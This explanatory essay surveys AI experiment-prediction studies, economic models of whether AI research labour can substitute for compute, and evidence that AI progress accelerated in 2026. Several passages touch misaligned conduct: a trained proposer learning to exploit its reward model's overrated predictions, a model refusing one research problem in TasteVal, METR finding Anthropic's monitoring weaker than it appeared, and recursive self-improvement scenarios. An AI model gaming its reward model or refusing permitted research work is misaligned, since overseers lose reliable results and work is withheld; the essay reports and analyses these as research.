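To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a laboratory needs about three million tests without a failure. It may well be able to run that many. But the result applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both, and three million more tests of the same kind wouldn't establish either. Monitoring real use could provide better evidence, but METR found Anthropic's monitoring weaker than it had appeared. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because of what the models of July 2026 couldn't do, so someone has to judge the risk again for each more capable model.

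## Can AI researchers predict an experiment instead of running it?

AI researchers can only partly replace experiments with predictions. Language models can rank small, familiar kinds of experiments before anyone runs them, and in three studies from the second half of 2026 this saved roughly a third of the computing. The predictions get worse for unfamiliar proposals, and no published test seems to cover very large training runs, where each correct prediction would save the most.

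A research world model, which predicts the result of a proposed AI experiment, is the closest thing AI research has to TCAD. Process engineers replace wafers with computing, whereas AI researchers replace a large computation with a smaller one, using an existing model to predict how training a new one would turn out. A TCAD simulator works through the manufacturing steps in order, while a research world model skips the training steps and relies on what it has learned about similar experiments, so in that respect it is more like an experienced engineer's guess than a simulation.

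### From a proposed change to a predicted gain

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested the procedure on the widest range of experiments so far. A researcher first describes the setup in text: the model to improve, its training data and settings, the computing budget and the test that will score the result. Next comes the proposed change, as code or as new settings. The researcher can also supply records of past experiments, each with its own setup, change and measured gain. A language model reads all this and returns a single number,

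$$\hat{g} = M(E, a, H),$$

where $E$ is the setup, $a$ the change, $H$ the history of past experiments and $\hat{g}$ the predicted gain over the unchanged setup. The researcher repeats this for every candidate, runs only the few with the highest predicted gains, and adds their results to $H$ before the next round.

Scoring 16 candidates with Claude Opus 5 cost about $6.30. A typical experiment in the study took 42 GPU-hours, or about $127, so a round of predictions cost about 5% as much as running one candidate.

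### How much past results help

The team, mostly from Amazon, collected 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 GPU-hours. The experiments came from nine setups, which covered training language models from scratch, improving trained ones and making a finished one run faster. The team held back some of the results and compared the predicted ranking with the real one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one.

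When the model had no past results, the mean correlation between predicted and actual gains across five setups was 0.506. With records from the same setup, it rose to 0.774. If gains are roughly normally distributed, the model put about 79% of pairs in the right order with those records, up from 68%. Records from other setups helped less. In a separate test on five setups for training from scratch, they raised the mean correlation from 0.628 to 0.729, and in two of the five the improvement could be due to chance.

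Records also mattered more than the choice of predictor. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one setup. The worst model with records (0.638) did slightly better than the best without them (0.621). Without records, letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. With records, it reached 0.892 at its lowest reasoning setting.

Past results can mislead a predictor that ignores which setup they came from. One proposed change to a small language model called Nanochat was a variant of Muon, a newer optimizer. A simple nearest-neighbour method, which takes the median gain from the most similar past changes, predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), because similar changes had mostly helped in the other setups. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model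 worse by 0.036. The language model used as a predictor saw no records and predicted that the model would get worse by 0.035, presumably because it could use the recipe and general knowledge of Muon. Across the five setups, the nearest-neighbour method with records from other setups ranked changes much less accurately than the language model did without records.

To test whether better rankings lead to better research, the team replayed a research project using experiments whose results it already had. In each of eight rounds, 16 new candidates arrived and the predictor chose three to "run". Over the 24 choices, a predictor that started with records from the same setup found a best gain 15.8% higher than one that started with none. Starting with records from other setups raised the best gain by 11.6%.

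These percentages measure the value of the records, because a language model chose the candidates on both sides of the comparison. Comparing the model's choices with random ones measures the value of prediction itself. The best of three candidates picked at random from 16 was worse than the best of all 16 by an average of 0.0132 bits per byte. When the language model picked the three, this gap fell to 0.0028 without records and 0.0007 with them, so most of the benefit came from general knowledge the model already had. The further gain from records, 0.0021, was smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.005 between repeated runs of the unchanged recipe.

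### Calibration by another name

Past results adapt a research world model's general knowledge to one particular setup, roughly as measured wafers do for TCAD. Calibrating the world model is simpler, because the researcher only adds the records to its prompt and doesn't adjust any parameters. But, as with wafers, the experiments used for calibration must be subtracted from the number saved.

In the replayed project, the predictor started with records of 244 past experiments, which Wang and colleagues did not count toward the budget. Experiments on that setup took about 18 GPU-hours each, so the records represent about 4,400 GPU-hours, compared with about 430 for the 24 experiments the predictor chose. No laboratory would use ten times its budget to get a 15.8% better result, but laboratories produce such records anyway and can reuse them. Records from other setups gave about three quarters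 of the benefit, so a laboratory can also carry some of its calibration over to the next model. TCAD engineers often can't do this between process nodes.

Calibration also goes out of date, sometimes quickly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose better experiments, using a research world model's predictions as the reward because real experiments would have been far too expensive. The team calculated that a typical training run of this kind would need 25,600 real experiments, at about 45 GPU-hours each, and cost more than $16 million.

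In one version, the research world model kept the same 100 records throughout. Early in training, it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, it did so 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. The proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposals that the research world model overrated. For example, the research world model predicted that a certain optimizer change would help Nanochat, but the change did harm in real runs. By halfway through training, the share of Nanochat proposals that used this change had risen from 30% to 79%.

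In the main version, Lin and colleagues regularly ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the real results to the records. The harmful optimizer change fell to 8% of Nanochat proposals, and the research world model kept picking the better proposal at least 61% of the time, which isn't much better than chance but was enough to train on. With 200 real experiments in total, the average proposal gained 16% more than it did with a research world model that had the same number of records but no updates. It's less clear that updating itself helped, because a version that ran randomly chosen proposals during training did worse than the one with no updates. Either the choice of experiments matters a great deal or these comparisons are noisy.

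The mathematics gives a reason to keep running some real experiments. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, write the predicted score as

$$\hat{r} = r + b + \xi,$$

where $r$ is the true score, $b$ a systematic bias and $\xi$ random noise. They prove a limit on how far an agent trained on such predictions can end up from the best possible one. Smaller training steps reduce the part of the limit that comes from noise. The part that comes from bias grows with the square of the largest bias, and neither longer training nor smaller steps can remove it. The team's remedy was to run about 10% of the groups of proposals for real and use them to correct the predictions for the rest. This made training three to four times as fast, and the resulting agents did at least as well as those trained entirely on real results.

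A process engineer who lets an algorithm search a TCAD simulator for the best settings runs the same risk, because the search will tend to find settings for which the simulator's predictions are too optimistic. Comparing the simulator with wafers from the last round may not reveal the error if nobody has tried those settings.

### Predicting with less to go on

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well language models predict experiments without any past results. They had three models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight small machine-learning competitions, and asked five models to predict the new score from the code and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results ($R^2 =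 0.49$). Across tasks, $R^2$ ranged from 0.39 for identifying dog breeds to 0.94 for detecting toxic comments.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because a real change of two standard deviations corresponded to a prediction of only about 1.2 from the best model. But any imperfect predictor will show this pattern, since extreme results are partly due to things it couldn't foresee. A researcher deciding what to run has the prediction and wants to know the result, so the useful slope is the one in the other direction. The two slopes multiply to $R^2$, which gives

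$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80.$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too large.

A researcher can also start a run and predict the rest of it. Zhao and colleagues gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the runs' settings and code. On smooth loss curves, the best model's error was about a third of the error from assuming the curve stays flat. A statistical curve fitter given no description of the experiment did almost as well. The language models had a clearer lead in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts and its progress is noisier, but their errors there were much larger. They were also poor at spotting runs that would fail. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs,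 no general monitor caught half of the failures in advance.

In the same study, two models correctly predicted the better run in all 36 pairs that differed by a code change, even though the change took effect only after the part of the run they had seen. All 36 pairs tested the same change, which froze part of the model being trained early in the run, with different settings and random starts. The result therefore shows only that the two models could predict the effect of this one change.

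In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the output of about 497,000 past programs, more than half of which had crashed, rather than using a large general model with a few hundred records. For new programs on the same tasks, the small model predicted essentially the right output, including error messages and scores, 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general model they tried. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, the failures that use the most computing time.

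In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) found that language models were unreliable at forecasting exact results, so they asked the models only which candidate was better. At each step, a research agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament to choose one to run. This raised the agent's average score over 20 tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Running all 15 candidates every time and keeping the best gave 0.748, not counting the extra computing against the agent. Prediction alone achieved about 40% of the gain from running every candidate, and prediction with pilots about 70%. Always picking the candidate with the best hidden test score would have raised the agent's score only to 0.759, about 11% above the unguided agent's, because a predictor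 can choose only among the programs the agent has written.

Three of these teams measured savings in computing, and their figures are close together:

| | What the prediction decided | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Which candidate program to run | About 38% of the time needed to reach the same score | Choosing at random |
| Ko and colleagues | Whether to run the chosen program at all | 30–40% of running time | Running every chosen program |
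| Zhao and colleagues | Which training runs to continue after the first 20% | 34% and 43% of the training budget, in two groups of runs | Continuing the runs currently ahead |

These savings correspond to speed-ups of about 1.4 to 1.8 times. The savings are close to the 30% that TCAD users reported for their successful projects in 2008, but the agreement may mean little because each study used a different baseline. The figures from Zhao and colleagues cover only training from scratch. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the predictions were no better than continuing the runs that were currently ahead.

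### TasteVal and the compute multiplier

A good forecast helps a researcher only if it leads to better choices of experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured those choices directly. It gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, such as selecting training data or training a small language model, each with a limit of 40 hours on one GPU. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them, so programming skill hardly affected the comparison. At least two experts tried each problem, and their best attempt became the human baseline.

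The main measure is the compute multiplier. Suppose the best expert uses all 40 hours to reach a certain score, and a model reaches that score after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is

$$\frac{40}{20} = 2.$$

If the model does worse than the expert, the calculation takes the model's final score and compares how long each took to reach it. A model that needs 40 hours to reach a score the expert had after 10 has a multiplier of 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn then average over attempts and problems with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one problem and 1 on another gives 2 overall. They compare the strongest and weakest models with the experts indirectly, through an intermediate model.

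A multiplier of 2 means the work takes half the time on the same hardware, which is different from needing half the hardware for the same time. Each experimenter ran one experiment at a time and could learn from every result before choosing the next experiment. A second GPU would have let them run more experiments at once, but it wouldn't have given them more rounds of learning from results.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one), and multipliers often varied by more than a factor of ten between them. The next two models had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals included 1, so they may be no better than the experts.

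The difference in final results was much smaller. After the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 had improved on a naive solution 1.14 times as much as the expert had. Progress tends to slow late in a project, so a small lead in score can correspond to many hours of computing. The best models' compute multiplier has also grown faster, doubling about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Forecasts built on the multiplier therefore depend heavily on whether the multiplier or the final score better describes research at a large laboratory.

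Jaffe and Sherburn separately asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the problems, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same project. Recent models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier is growing, so better prediction is probably not the main reason models have become better at choosing experiments, unless small gains in accuracy matter a lot.

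The problems were deliberately convenient. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, every experiment fitted on one GPU, and the experimenter always had a clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this harder version, so nobody knows whether they would have done any better. TasteVal also doesn't test how researchers choose which problem to work on, which may be the most important part of their judgement.

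### Unfamiliar ideas

"Unfamiliar" can mean a known idea in a new setting or a new idea, and most of the evidence is about new settings. Ko and colleagues left three tasks out of their model's training, and its accuracy on them was 53.3%, compared with 77.9% on familiar tasks. It still did better than much larger general models. Lin and colleagues tested their trained proposer on a family of language models that they had left out of both its training and the records. Its average gain was about two and a half times that of GPT-6 Sol, a much stronger general model, even when GPT-6 Sol had past results from other families in its prompt.

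There is almost no evidence on predicting experiments that test entirely new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions by originality, and neither these nor the human solutions contained a component that was missing from the published literature. The other studies mostly tested changes to settings, data, code and known components. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can't recall the results of a design nobody has tried, so it has to work out the design's effect from how training works. A predictor that knew only the LSTM and its variants would have had little basis for estimating how much better the transformer would be.

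Even for ordinary changes, a confident prediction can be badly wrong. In one of the dog-breed experiments, an AI model was asked for a plausible change that would do harm. It proposed making a classifier's regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, ten times as strong. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose by a standard deviation. A laboratory that ran only the highest-ranked proposals would never have found this out, so it couldn't have used the result to correct later predictions.

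One remedy is to run some experiments because their predicted results are uncertain. Ko and colleagues gave programs with uncertain predictions a bonus when choosing which to run. In a direct comparison, the resulting solutions beat 45% of human competitors on average, against 39% without the bonus. Running these experiments uses some of the computing that prediction saves, much as a process team might use a few wafers to test settings that its simulator covers poorly.

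### Large runs

Prediction would save the most per experiment in large training runs, but these are also the runs with the fewest past results. The five setups in which Wang and colleagues supplied records from the same setup already show the problem. The costs here are averages, and the last two columns give the rank correlation:

| Setup | GPU-hours per experiment | Past results supplied | Without them | With them |
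|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a finished model run faster | 16 | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Training a 100-million-parameter model | 18 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Improving a small model at mathematics | 37 | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Training a model that generates text by diffusion | 72 | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning for programming | 407 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The most expensive experiments had by far the fewest past results and the least accurate ranking. Five setups are too few to establish that cost was the reason, and reinforcement learning is hard to predict anyway. But expensive experiments will usually have fewer past results, and a laboratory training its largest model yet has none at that size. Chipmakers using TCAD have the same difficulty at the start of each process node.

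A laboratory could instead predict a small proxy experiment and assume that the large run will agree with it, but the two sources of error then add up. Suppose a research world model picks the better of two small runs 79% of the time, and the better small run indicates the better large one 80% of the time, about what Magnusson and colleagues found for datasets. If the errors are independent, the prediction is right about the large run when both steps are right or both are wrong:

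$$0.79 \times 0.80 + 0.21 \times 0.20 \approx 0.67.$$

Choosing at random would be right half the time, so 67% accuracy is useful for drawing up a shortlist but a weak basis for committing months of computing to one design.

Leading laboratories have run far more experiments than any of these teams, including many larger ones, and their private records may support better predictions than published records do. The laboratories could also save a lot without predicting their largest runs, since Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs are only a small part of research spending. Much of the rest goes to smaller experiments, for which a laboratory is more likely to have relevant records and can afford to check its predictions.

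## Can more research labour make up for limited compute?

More research labour can almost certainly make up for some missing compute, but nobody has measured how much. The main attempt to estimate this from AI laboratories' own data produced two opposite answers. AI progress sped up in 2026, but compute grew too, so the speed-up doesn't show what abundant labour would achieve with a fixed set of chips.

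Once AI systems can do the thinking and coding in AI research, a laboratory could have the equivalent of thousands or millions of researchers, while the number of chips for their experiments stayed about the same, at least for a while. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI systems that speed up AI research could start a runaway feedback loop. Sceptics reply that these researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, and would need more experiments for each discovery as the easy discoveries ran out.

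### The production function and its ceiling

Both sides use a formula that economists developed for the wider economy, the constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \left[aK^r + (1-a)L^r\right]^{1/r}.$$

Here $Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is research compute, $L$ is cognitive labour and $a$ is the weight on compute. $Y$, $K$ and $L$ all equal 1 today. $r$ determines the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-r)$, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, unlimited labour gives unlimited speed even with fixed compute. If it is below 1, $r$ is negative and the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

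To find that limit, hold $K$ at 1 and let $L$ grow. With a negative $r$, the term $L^r$ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

$$Y_{\max} = a^{1/r}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $r = -0.2$, this is $0.5^{-5} = 32$. No number of AI researchers could then make software improve more than 32 times as fast as today. The table gives the speed for other values of $r$, again with $a = 0.5$:

| $r$ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
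|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results in every row, so we may learn little from early experience with AI researchers about where the ceiling is.

The ceiling also depends heavily on $a$, which participants in the debate have mostly set at 0.5 for convenience. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, $a$ is compute's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 for $r = -0.2$, and from 5.7 to 2.8 for $r = -0.4$. These figures are rough because the estimate covers training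 as well as experiments, but the choice of $a$ matters about as much as the choice of $r$.

### Why a fast start may not last

A high speed is not yet an accelerating one, because new ideas may get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two effects. If $A$ is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, it improves at the rate

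$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $F$ is the production function above, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ determines how past progress affects new progress, and $\lambda$ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Better algorithms also let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so $L$ grows with $A$.

Suppose $\phi = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. If labour can easily replace compute, $F$ grows roughly in proportion to $A$, and $dA/dt$ grows as $A^{1.3}$. The algorithms' growth rate has then risen by about half by the time they are four times as good. If compute is a bottleneck, $F$ stops growing once it reaches its ceiling, and $dA/dt$ grows only as $A^{0.5}$. From then on, each fourfold improvement in the algorithms halves their growth rate.

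With an elasticity below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if $\phi$ is above 1. But then a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A bottleneck would therefore probably end the acceleration, though it wouldn't rule out a large temporary speed-up.

### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a laboratory will shift its spending towards an input that gets cheaper, and will shift further if that input easily replaces the other. This gives

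$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant},$$

where $w$ is a researcher's wage and $p$ is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the amount of compute per employee grew even faster than its relative price fell. The estimate was $\sigma = 2.58$, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, a laboratory uses about six times as much of it per researcher. On this reading, the two inputs are good substitutes.

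The second version of the calculation counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs, instead of raw compute. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of one of these experiments rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, so they probably couldn't easily replace experiments with research labour. This version gave $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

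The two versions diverge because they assume researchers need experiments of different sizes. The price of compute is the right one to use if researchers can learn what they need from small runs, but the price of a large experiment is right if they need runs near the size of the final model. Evidence on proxy experiments gives some support to both assumptions, since small runs often show which dataset is better but can give badly wrong estimates of how many times to repeat it.

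Neither estimate is solid. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year. Holding this fraction constant affects the estimates, although its exact value doesn't. With a constant fraction, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, but the second version is supposed to measure how laboratories adjust that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second version's regression, which probably explains much of its very close fit ($R^2 = 0.98$).

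The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below the dividing line of 1 is quite possible. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Epoch AI's bottleneck and Davidson's replies

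Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where inputs usually complement each other. It cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, Epoch argued, software-driven acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. In his reply, the 2025 Forethought note, Tom Davidson reconstructed this as a ceiling of about six times today's speed. Other economic estimates put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

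Davidson first questions how much we can learn from factories. In the data behind these estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. Factory data also measure the number of workers but not their ability. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one.

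These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't provide a better one. A survey of eight people about a hypothetical staff is also weak evidence.

The next reply is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train twice as many models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest runs, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those they can run. Davidson points out that training runs outgrew the supply of chips over a decade, so the world could run far fewer such experiments by the end of it, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This casts some doubt on the second version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, which assumes that number stayed constant. The evidence isn't decisive, because the number of researchers grew quickly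 over the same decade and progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

Davidson also argues that clever labour can save compute directly. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose and design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise the code. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. In the formula, making compute go $m$ times as far raises the ceiling $m$-fold. Predicting results before running experiments has saved about a third of the compute in published tests, which makes $m$ about 1.5. The best model in TasteVal had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to human experts, which would raise a ceiling of 5.7 to about 13. To raise that ceiling to 32, AI researchers would have to make compute go nearly six times as far. That seems possible, but nobody has demonstrated it on the large experiments that matter most here.

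Finally, Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because there seem to be many ways to use abundant labour, some of which need few experiments. This leads to a best guess for $r$ between −0.2 and 0. Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (actual compute times the efficiency of the algorithms) by at least 100,000 within a year.

The simple formula both sides use doesn't account for the chips needed to run AI labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that run AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so a laboratory that wants much more labour may have to take chips from experiments or from customers.

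### Can chip data supply the missing number?

The TCAD surveys look like a way to estimate the elasticity of substitution in a similar kind of research. Between 2002 and 2008, computing became much cheaper, but engineers kept reporting that simulation saved about 30% of development time. If simulation could easily replace experiments on wafers, engineers should have moved more of the work into simulation as its price fell, and saved a larger share of time. They didn't report a larger saving, so simulation and wafers would seem to be complements. By analogy, AI labour and experiments might be too.

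The flaw is that engineers need useful predictions, and the surveys didn't measure what those cost. Suppose the price of a calculation halved every 18 months, a 16-fold fall over the six years. If simulating a smaller transistor well took 16 times as many calculations, a useful prediction would have cost as much in 2008 as in 2002. Engineers would then have had no reason to shift work into simulation, however easily it could replace wafers. The line would have been flat whether the elasticity was 0.3 or 3.

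Rising difficulty is a realistic explanation, because smaller transistors did need models that took more computation. Whitfill and Wu's data have the same problem, since the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. To estimate an elasticity from the chip data, we would need the cost of a prediction that engineers trusted enough to skip running a wafer, and no survey collected it. Even then, the elasticity would measure how well simulation replaces wafers, which may differ from how well labour replaces compute.

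Chipmaking offers somewhat better evidence on whether feedback sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that in semiconductors, as in other established industries, steady progress has required ever more research effort. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold even though their computers kept getting faster. In models of this kind, if the feedback had been self-sustaining, progress would have accelerated without the extra researchers. So a technology can contribute to its own development for decades without causing self-sustaining acceleration, at least while people do most of the thinking.

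### OpenAI's pretraining record

If AI labour were already making up for limited compute, AI models might improve faster than the growth in compute can explain. OpenAI's latest data seem at first to show this faster improvement. In November 2026, its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 to encourage laboratories to share such measurements for safety (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

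*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate this loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gives the right token a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22 on it, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. OpenAI measured all the models on the same set of code, which it had taken from its own codebase and kept out of their training.

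*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose by about 2% a year at first and then at a rate of 17% a year.

Computing worldwide didn't speed up in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If multiplying training compute by a given factor always lowered the loss by the same amount, a sevenfold faster fall in the loss would require compute to grow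 by a factor of $3.3^7$, or more than 4,000, every year. Under actual scaling laws, compute would have to grow even faster, because each further multiplication lowers the loss by a little less.

Steady growth in the world's chips therefore can't explain the break, but OpenAI's training runs didn't grow steadily with them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

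In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AIs doing research. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which let it apply all the human research from those years and catch up on compute in a few large steps. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If available compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a laboratory that has stood still for two years can make its next run about 11 times as large. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but treats it as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

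The most useful missing information is how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. That chart still wouldn't separate the work of people from that of AI systems.

The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. A larger share of code in the training data could lower the loss on code without improving the model as much elsewhere. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, but that was long before the break and so is unlikely to explain it. The acceleration may still be real, but a line fitted to a few models released within one year can't support a figure as precise as 7.1.

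### How much of the speed-up came from AI labour?

If loss falls seven times as fast, AI progress isn't necessarily seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

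Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend while two indices of capability didn't. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

The best evidence for an effect of AI labour comes from METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's report, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

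A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up simply because the company was late in applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed about a year earlier, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and its coding agents were still poor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and also attributes it to reasoning models. METR's unusually deep access to Anthropic counts in favour of its view, but the timing at OpenAI shows that progress can double in speed without AI doing much of the research.

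Better data are another candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over those years, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI systems are well suited to filtering and rewriting text, so they may have produced part of any gain from data. However, the study doesn't cover the 2026 models or the laboratories' private data.

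OpenAI's pretraining and Anthropic's models overall improved unusually fast in 2026. AI labour probably contributed to both, and METR's investigation suggests that its contribution at Anthropic was large. But neither company kept its compute fixed, so neither case shows that labour can replace compute. We could see the same results if AI researchers were making good use of a growing supply of chips but would stall without it.

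To get closer to an answer, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit estimate so far. They ask whether better AI improves research enough for AI progress to accelerate with no growth in people or chips. Their condition is

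$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per point} \times 6.5 > 1.$$

The first term, the return to research, compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. It is set to 1 because both were roughly tripling each year. The second term is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third, 6.5, is the number of points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. For the product of the three to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

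Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If that is right, each point added

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, so its average since early 2025 may be lower than the current gain.

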